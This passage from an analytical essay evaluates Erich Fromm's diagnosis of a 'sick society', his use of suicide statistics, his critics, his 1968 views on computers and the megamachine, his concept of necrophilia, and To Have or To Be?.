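| Norway | 7.84 | 0.38 | 8.22 |
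| Republic of Ireland | 3.70 | 0.54 | 4.24 |

The five countries with the highest suicide rates also had the highest combined rates. All except Finland were near the top of a separate table on alcoholism in ten countries, where the United States came first and France second. These were among the most prosperous, peaceful and democratic countries in the world. Fromm suggested that a comfortable middle-class life left people intensely bored, and that some of them escaped through drink or suicide. He conceded that the figures proved nothing in themselves but called them "startling".

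The inference does not hold, and Fromm's own tables contain much of the evidence against it. Norway was also peaceful and democratic, yet its suicide rate was about the same as Spain's and less than a quarter of Denmark's. Portugal was a poor dictatorship with a higher suicide rate than England or Canada. Fromm named Spain and Italy among the countries with the lowest suicide and homicide rates, but Norway and Scotland had lower combined rates than either. He also wrote that suicide and alcoholism "largely coincide". Across the ten countries with figures for both, the two rankings correlate at only about 0.5, which could well be due to chance with so few countries.

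The data have other weaknesses. Fromm used figures from a single year, just after a world war that had affected these countries very differently. Suicide carried a heavy stigma in Catholic countries, so families and officials had a reason to record it as an accident. National averages also cannot show who killed themselves, so even if rich countries always had more suicides, the victims might have been their poor, sick or lonely inhabitants.

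Fromm also used the table to argue against Freud's theory of a death instinct. He thought the theory implied a roughly constant amount of destructiveness, which people turn either on themselves or on others, but the combined rates of suicide and murder ranged from 4.24 to 35.76. However, these are only two forms of destructiveness, and the table leaves out war, which is the largest.

### Alienation and communitarian socialism

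Fromm's main diagnosis rests on his description of modern life, not on these tables. Alienated people, he wrote, do not experience themselves as the creators of their own acts. At work, they carry out one small part of a process that others have planned, so the product has little to do with them. As consumers, they passively "drink in" films, crime reports and liquor. They also worship what they have made, such as the state, the machine and success. Mattick (1956) regarded this largely as an elaboration of commodity fetishism, Marx's term for the way people treat relations among themselves as properties of the goods they exchange.

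Fromm ends the book by warning that people, who had once been in danger of becoming slaves, might now become robots. He thought these robots would eventually destroy their world and themselves out of boredom, because human beings cannot stay sane without meaning.

His remedy was communitarian socialism. Everyone who worked in an enterprise would share in running it, and citizens would discuss politics in small face-to-face groups. State ownership was not enough for him, since Soviet managers gave orders just as capitalist ones did. He also wanted adult education for the whole population and a revival of "collective art", his term for singing, dancing and celebrating together. These changes had to come at once, because progress in one sphere alone would fail.

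Paul Kecskemeti, who reviewed the book for Commentary's *The Study of Man*, agreed that industrial life could make people feel like nobody in particular, but he thought Fromm's remedy would make things worse. If workers took over management, somebody would still have to coordinate them and settle their conflicts. Kecskemeti expected these new political controls to restrict individuals more than managers did. This is a serious gap in Fromm's plan, because sharing power does not remove the need for it. But Kecskemeti went too far in claiming that Fromm expected nothing but love and reason to follow. Fromm wrote in his foreword that he did not insist on each particular measure.

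In his Commentary review, Kecskemeti also objected to the concept of alienation itself. He argued that nobody is the sole creator of their acts, because everything we do depends on other people and on circumstances. He attributed Fromm's ideal to a neurotic fear of being dominated. The first point is sound, but the second diagnoses Fromm, much as Fromm diagnosed whole nations, and is no argument against his theory.

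### The case against a universal standard

Many psychiatrists and anthropologists rejected the idea of a sick society. To them, mental health meant functioning in one's own society. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict had argued in the 1930s that trances and visions, which would count as symptoms in New York, could earn a person respect elsewhere. A doctor can check whether people work, sleep, keep friends and feel distress. But if Fromm may call a contented and competent person ill, nothing that person says or does can count against the diagnosis.

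On this view, Fromm's standard is a list of his own values. He wrote that every sense of identity based on the group leaves people dependent and therefore weak. In many societies, knowing one's place in a family or clan is what makes someone an adult. A critic who calls this immaturity is judging other people by the ideals of an educated European individualist, and medical language hides that these ideals are open to dispute.

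Fromm thought the defenders of adjustment also relied on unstated values. He quoted the psychiatrist Edward Strecker, who defined maturity as, among other things, the ability to stick to a job and to do more than it requires. Fromm remarked that these were the virtues listed in advertisements for junior executives. He was right about Strecker, but this shows only that both sides relied on values. A relativist can also condemn a cruel society on moral grounds without calling its members ill.

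The political theorist John Schaar made the most thorough criticism in *Escape from Authority* (1961). He argued that Fromm never explained how to examine a society for illness. Fromm's standard of health was so demanding that no known society had met it, so he could not have learned it by studying healthy societies. Schaar concluded that Fromm was a moralist who presented his case as science. This is a fair verdict on the opening chapter of *The Sane Society*, with its tables.

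Schaar also thought Fromm contradicted himself. Fromm wrote that social pathology was merely the pathology of many individuals, and that there was no separate entity that could be ill. If so, Schaar asked, how can society make its members ill? This objection is weaker than it looks, because a factory's working hours exist only because people keep to them, yet they can exhaust everyone who works there. Fromm only needed to claim that such arrangements harm people, not that society is a separate entity that can be ill.

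Schaar's criticism of Fromm's ethics was more successful. He described an American prisoner in Korea who threw a sick comrade out of a hut into the freezing cold, where the man died. Fromm could call the soldier unproductive, and therefore unhealthy. But if each individual is the sole source of value, as Schaar understood Fromm to believe, the soldier owed his comrade nothing. Fromm could reply that all people have the same needs and that one person's needs give others a reason to help. The second claim is plausible, but it is a moral principle that does not follow from the soldier's own mental health.

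Schaar thought Fromm relied on love to fill this gap, and doubted that it could. He argued that love means choosing one person over others, so it cannot hold a society together. In the chapter *Behold, the Man*, Schaar added that the modern trouble was a lack of legitimate authority. Fromm wanted to get rid of irrational authorities, but in Schaar's view these had only taken the place of a rational authority that was already gone. Most people, he claimed, cannot work out their own ideals and need rules and leaders. This view of human nature differs from Fromm's, but Schaar offered no better evidence for it than Fromm did for his.

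### Whether human needs can be known apart from culture

The dispute depends on whether anyone can establish what human beings need independently of the culture that shaped them. Fromm gave three arguments that this is possible.

Fromm first argued from history. If people were blank paper, a ruler could make them content with anything, but oppressed people become apathetic or full of hatred, or they rebel, and eventually the system breaks down. This counts against the idea that people are infinitely flexible. But Fromm allowed for so many reactions, over so long a time, that hardly any history could prove him wrong.

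He also said that Moses, Confucius, Lao-tse, Buddha, Isaiah, Socrates and Jesus had all taught the same norms, with little or no influence on one another. They agreed much less than he claimed. Fromm's definition of health includes breaking away from ties to the clan, whereas Confucius made duty to one's parents the root of virtue.

The third argument is the best one. We know that food is a need because people everywhere starve without it, and Fromm held that psychological needs could be identified in the same way, by the damage that deprivation does. There is good evidence of this for relatedness. In the 1940s the psychoanalyst René Spitz observed infants in an institution that fed them and kept them clean but gave them very little personal contact. Many fell badly behind in development, and many died. Infants so young had hardly had time to learn from their culture to want company.

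But this evidence shows only that people need ties to others, not that universal love is a healthier tie than loyalty to one's clan, or that a sense of self based on one's own powers is better than one based on belonging. Fromm's verdict on modern society depends on these rankings. Testing them would require comparing people who meet the same need in different ways, using signs of harm that both sides accept, such as distress, violence or early death. Fromm looked for such evidence in suicide rates, but he compared whole countries in a single year and never measured how their inhabitants met the needs on his list.

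## Computers, the megamachine and the later books

Fromm warned in 1955 that people might become robots. By 1968 he thought computers had brought that danger much closer. He also believed that the enthusiasm for a presidential candidate was better evidence of discontent than the suicide rates in *The Sane Society*.

### The campaign of 1968

Senator Eugene McCarthy of Minnesota challenged President Lyndon Johnson for the Democratic nomination because he wanted to end the war in Vietnam. In Columbia University Press' *Part 2 of an Interview with Lawrence J. Friedman*, Fromm's biographer calls him the campaign's "principal funder and platform architect". This is probably too strong, because The New York Review of Books describes Fromm as an adviser, and a few very rich backers, such as the General Motors heir Stewart Mott, gave McCarthy hundreds of thousands of dollars.

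On 11 June the journalist Edwin Newman interviewed Fromm for the NBC series *Speaking Freely*. The transcript appeared as *Is man alive?* (2012). Fromm told Newman that many Americans were bored, lonely and anxious but did not dare to notice it, and he guessed that half the population dimly felt something was wrong. When Newman asked how he knew, Fromm mentioned the letters he received and the faces he watched while he lectured. He conceded that this would have been mere personal observation without the McCarthy campaign, which he called "the proof" because it showed how many people were "thirsty for life".

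The New Hampshire primary vote does not support Fromm's description of McCarthy's supporters. *Continuity and Change in American Politics* (Converse, Miller and colleagues, 1969) found that, among those who backed McCarthy there, people who wanted a harder line against North Vietnam outnumbered those who wanted to withdraw by nearly three to two. Many of them evidently just wanted to punish Johnson. Fromm's description may fit the student volunteers better, though they could have opposed the war without being bored.

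McCarthy lost the nomination in August. *The Revolution of Hope*, the book Fromm was writing at the time of the interview, came out in October, too late to help McCarthy's campaign.

### The second industrial revolution and the megamachine

Fromm told Newman that in the first industrial revolution, steam, oil and electricity replaced the muscles of animals and people. In the second, he said, computers were taking over thinking, which until then only humans could do. He expected this to change society so much that the French and Russian revolutions would look like "ripples of history".

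Fromm borrowed the word "megamachine" from Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), Mumford used it for a society organised so completely that people function as its parts. One of his earliest examples was the ancient Egyptians, who built the pyramids with hardly any machinery because they could direct the work and thoughts of thousands of people towards one goal. Fromm believed that Americans were already living in a modern megamachine. He began *The Revolution of Hope* by warning of a mechanised society "directed by computers", whose members would be "well-fed and entertained, yet passive".

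Fromm thought that two rules programmed the people in this society. One was that people ought to do whatever is technically possible. Under this rule, they should travel into space or make more devastating weapons simply because they can. People in older traditions had asked instead whether an action was good for human beings, true or beautiful.

The other rule was maximum efficiency. A hospital or university can deal with large numbers of people more smoothly if it treats them as interchangeable, so individuality becomes an obstacle. Fromm doubted that this was even efficient, because bored employees put less energy into their jobs.

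Fromm did not think anybody had planned all this. He thought the rules followed from the logic of the system itself. In his view, the rulers of Egypt had a vision, and people still enjoy the result after 4,000 years. But "our elite, I think, has no plan and no vision," he told Newman.

The rule about technical possibility is too simple, however. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although all three could have continued. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons. President Kennedy chose the moon landing largely to beat the Soviet Union. Rivalry explains Fromm's examples better than a belief that everything possible must be done. But rivalry also supports his point about planning, because two governments that fear each other can end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

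### Fromm's remedies and his critics

Fromm thought computers could provide the material basis for a better life, and he did not call for a return to life before machines. "Nobody wants to be rid of the computers," he said. In the interview he returned to the face-to-face groups he had proposed in 1955, now describing them as a replacement for the old town meeting. Computers could count the groups' votes within a day, and the groups together might serve as an additional lower house. He also wanted a public study of which needs help people grow and which harm them, and compared this to food and drug laws.

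In the book Fromm added a national council of respected citizens, who would speak publicly on the country's aims, with local clubs and smaller groups to support it. These proposals depend on somebody being able to supply the groups with objective information and decide which needs are harmful. Fromm thought both were possible but did not explain how to stop the people who did this work from becoming another elite.

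Fromm had a political reason for making concrete proposals. In a part he cut from the book, published as *Political Radicalism in the United States and Its Critique* (1990), he criticised young radicals who protested without offering an alternative. He thought they were using revolutionary tactics in a country that was far from revolution, and that this only strengthened their opponents. He wrote that indignation can unite a crowd, but that people change their lives only if they have hope, and to have hope they need to see another way to live.

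A reviewer in Kirkus Reviews (1968) found Fromm too hopeful, because he assumed "too readily" that society could overcome public apathy without a violent upheaval. But Fromm told Newman that the megamachine was perhaps the more probable outcome. He compared society to a patient with a 15 per cent chance of survival, whose doctors would still do everything they could. The comparison justifies trying only if the treatment might work, and the reviewer had good reason to doubt that a council and discussion groups would be enough.

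Zbigniew Brzezinski, a political scientist at Columbia University, saw the same changes coming but put more trust in experts. He called the new order "technetronic", meaning shaped by technology and electronics, above all computers and communications. Fromm told Newman that Brzezinski believed "nothing can be changed" and that people had to make the best of it. This is unfair to the essay, which first appeared in the magazine *Encounter* and then in German. In *Amerika im technetronischen Zeitalter*, Brzezinski (1968) did treat the transition as under way, but he warned that governments would soon be able to watch every citizen almost continuously and that this could lead to a technocratic dictatorship. He also thought computers might allow Washington to hand power to local authorities without losing coordination. He ended by proposing a world congress on the philosophical problems of the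 new age.

Fromm also claimed that Brzezinski was prepared to defend America against the rest of the world with thermonuclear weapons. Newman rightly doubted that this was in the article. Brzezinski wrote only that the superpowers' weapons might impose some stability on the world. Two years later, in *Between Two Ages*, Brzezinski called it "an open question" whether technology would give individuals more choice, which does not fit Fromm's description of him as a complacent forecaster. Quigley (1970), in *Two Conflicting Views of the Same Society*, reviewed *Between Two Ages* together with Mumford's next book and treated "megamachine" and "technetronic era" as rival names for the same America.

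The two men's underlying disagreement was about who should make decisions. Brzezinski wanted society to find its most gifted members, train them and give them a growing role in government. Fromm thought that specialists were necessary only in a small technical field. He was convinced that a careful reader of the *New York Times* knew about as much about foreign policy as top State Department officials. The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the newspaper began publishing in 1971, showed that officials had known a great deal that its readers had not. They also showed that this knowledge had done little good, which lends some support to Fromm's view.

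The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan objected in *Noble purpose, but to what end?* that Fromm had misunderstood the technology. Factories had split work into separate steps and given people fixed roles and goals. McLuhan argued that electronic media did the opposite, surrounding everybody with the same information at once and dissolving fixed identities. In McLuhan's view, Fromm mistook the reversal of mechanisation for more of it, and his question of how to make technology serve human ends belonged to the nineteenth century.

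McLuhan was right that a computer network is not just a bigger assembly line, and Fromm's image of the cog obscures this. But Fromm had defined the second industrial revolution by the mechanisation of thought, and employers can use computers to divide up and supervise office work as well as to connect people. McLuhan's evidence was thin. He offered the miniskirt, "the ancient tribal costume", as a sign that television was making people tribal again. Even if electronic media do change people's identities, we can still ask whether the change is good for them.

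### The "computer-man"

Fromm's most direct comment on artificial intelligence is a short passage in *The Revolution of Hope* about the idea that people could build computers that do not differ from humans "in thinking, feeling, or any other aspect of functioning". He was more concerned with why this idea had become popular when it was so urgent to make existing humans more rational and peaceful than with whether such a "computer-man" was possible. He suspected that the idea often expressed "a flight from life" into the mechanical and purely intellectual.

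Fromm cited two authors in a footnote. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in *Mechanical Man* (1968) that manufacturers would one day be able to produce computers "completely undistinguishable" from people. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that there was "no reason to suppose machines have any limitations not shared by man". Minsky's sentence comes from a textbook on what machines can and cannot compute, and he was writing about limits there, not expressing a wish to replace anybody. Two scientists are weak evidence of what the public found attractive, and Fromm offered no evidence of either man's motives.

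Even if Fromm's suspicion about motives was correct, it would not show that the project was impossible or bad. A chemist who dislikes people may still discover a useful drug, and well-meaning people can do harm. Fromm set aside the question of whether the project was feasible. He came closer to condemning it for its motives, since he began with a suspicion about them and ended by calling the idea that computers could replace man and life "the manifestation of the pathology of today".

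Motives matter for predicting what people will do with a machine. Designers who find human beings unpredictable and tiresome might well build machines that keep people out of the way, so there is reason to find out what designers want, for example by comparing them with engineers in other fields. Fromm's point about priorities does not depend on motives. If research on humanlike machines used up talent and money that could prevent wars, it would be open to criticism even if everyone involved loved life. But Fromm did not show that the research took resources away from preventing wars, and he himself wrote that computers could improve life "in many respects".

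Fromm wrote that robots like men belonged "if anywhere, to the future", and that building them would be no problem once most people had become like robots. By late 2026 AI systems were proving new mathematical theorems and often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The future Fromm described has largely arrived as far as thinking is concerned, and engineers did not need people to become simpler first. These results do not show that machines feel anything, and they do not answer Fromm's question of why people want such machines.

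### Biophilia, necrophilia and the cybernetic man

The suspicion about the computer-man came from a theory Fromm introduced in *War Within Man* (1963) and developed in *The Heart of Man* (1964). He distinguished biophilia, the love of what lives and grows, from necrophilia, the attraction to what is dead or purely mechanical. He meant necrophilia in a non-sexual sense. He took the word from the Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno, who had used it in 1936 to condemn the slogan of one of Franco's generals, "Long live death!" A biophilic person, as Fromm described the type to Newman, loves growth in a plant or an idea as much as in a child. A necrophilic person fears whatever is spontaneous, because it is hard to control, and prefers things that can be counted and ordered. Most people are mixtures of the two.

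Fromm used this distinction to explain violence. Popular books by Konrad Lorenz and Desmond Morris had traced human aggression to instincts inherited from animals. Fromm replied that other primates were fairly peaceful, so the cause had to lie in the conditions of human life. He argued that people who cannot take part in life or create anything come to resent it. Destroying, like creating, gives them a sense of power, but it requires "nothing but a pistol".

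He repeated the argument about primates at length in *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness* (1973). From 1974 on, Jane Goodall's team in Tanzania watched one group of chimpanzees kill the members of a neighbouring group over several years. Fromm could no longer point to peaceful relatives to rule out an instinct for violence in humans, although the killings do not prove that humans have one.

In the same book Fromm distinguished defensive aggression, which people share with other animals, from malignant aggression, which serves no biological purpose. The malignant kind included necrophilia and sadism, the passion for complete control over others. He presented Hitler as a case of necrophilia and Heinrich Himmler as a case of sadism.

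He then described a modern type, the "cybernetic man", who approaches the world almost entirely through the intellect and treats people, including himself, as things to manage. This type has no interest in corpses or decay and prefers clean, shining machines, but Fromm still linked him to necrophilia because such people have turned away from life. Their feelings have withered, and Fromm compared the split between thought and feeling to a mild form of schizophrenia. In 1968 he had already found this split in writers who calmly discussed whether 80 million American deaths in a nuclear war would be acceptable. He considered it another case of the pathology of normalcy.

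Fromm's favourite example of someone who loved both machines and destruction was Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism. Marinetti praised war, speed and the racing car together in his first manifesto, which appeared in 1909, not in 1907 as Fromm told Newman. But many people like cars without wanting war, and one poet's case does not show that a love of machines and a love of destruction usually go together.

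Fromm also had some more systematic evidence. In *The Revolution of Hope* he cited a questionnaire that Michael Maccoby, his co-author in the Mexican study, had developed to distinguish life-loving from death-loving people. Fromm later reported that people with strong death-loving tendencies more often supported military power and the repression of dissenters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fromm counted a preference for "law and order" among the signs of necrophilia. If the interpreters looked for a love of order, they were bound to find many people who also wanted a stronger police force.

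Fromm's category of necrophilia is also too broad. It puts Hitler together with bureaucrats, tidy people and anyone who likes gadgets, and almost nothing could count against it. If fascination with filth and fascination with spotless metal are both signs of necrophilia, an observer can diagnose it from opposite kinds of behaviour. An interest in lifeless things also doesn't show indifference to life. An engineer who designs an artificial heart spends years on valves and pumps to keep somebody alive. Fromm's description of the strategists is more convincing because he could point to their lack of feeling about the deaths they were counting.

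### To Have or To Be?

Fromm gave his criticism of industrial society its final form in *To Have or To Be?* (1976). He began with what he called the Great Promise, that control of nature would bring material abundance, freedom and happiness for everyone. He argued that it had failed because satisfying every desire does not make people happy, and because people had become cogs in a bureaucratic machine whose managers influenced their tastes and opinions. He added that economic growth had benefited mainly the rich nations, and that technology now threatened the environment and perhaps all life. He drew on the reports to the Club of Rome, an international group that had warned of the limits to economic growth. He wrote that, for the first time in history, physical survival depended on a radical change in people's character.

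The evidence on happiness was mixed from the beginning. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin found that Americans had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer after 1946. This fits Fromm's argument. But Easterlin also found that, within a country, richer people were on average happier than poorer ones, which counts against the view that possessions contribute little to well-being.

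Fromm distinguished two modes of living. In the having mode, people base their sense of who they are on what they own, and treat knowledge, memories and even other people as property. In the being mode, they live by actively using their powers. In his example, one student at a lecture writes everything down to keep it and pass the exam, while another listens, responds and leaves with new questions. Fromm also compared two poems about a flower. Tennyson pulls his flower out of the wall, roots and all, to understand it, while the Japanese poet Bashō only looks at his.

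Fromm accepted that people need food, clothing, shelter and tools, and he called owning them "existential having". He objected to possession when it becomes the centre of a person's character. This qualification makes the theory more sensible but harder to apply, because whether a house is a shelter or a source of identity depends on what it means to its owner.

The reforms at the end of the book resemble those of 1968, although Fromm now went further:

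- Experts would study which kinds of consumption are good for people, and consumers would use organised boycotts to push industry in that direction.
- Workers' management and face-to-face groups would go ahead much as he had proposed in 1955.
- The law would forbid hypnotic methods in advertising and political propaganda.
- Everyone would receive a guaranteed yearly income, whether they worked or not.
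- Rich nations would close the gap between themselves and poor ones.
- Women would be free from male domination.
- A Supreme Cultural Council would advise governments and inform the public.
- Scientific research would be kept separate from its use in industry and defence.

Fromm added that none of this would help without nuclear disarmament. The guaranteed income is the best idea on the list, since it would let people leave a bad job or a bad marriage without anyone judging their needs. The plan for consumption has the same weakness as the earlier one. Fromm wanted to persuade consumers rather than coerce them, but he relied on experts to know which needs were healthy, and his theory of human needs had not settled that question.

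The book's most enthusiastic readers were in West Germany and Italy, where it became a bestseller and people in the environmental and peace movements took it up. Fromm was living in Locarno by then, close to both countries, and his radio talks in German widened his audience. The book had much less impact in the United States, where he had been famous in the 1950s.
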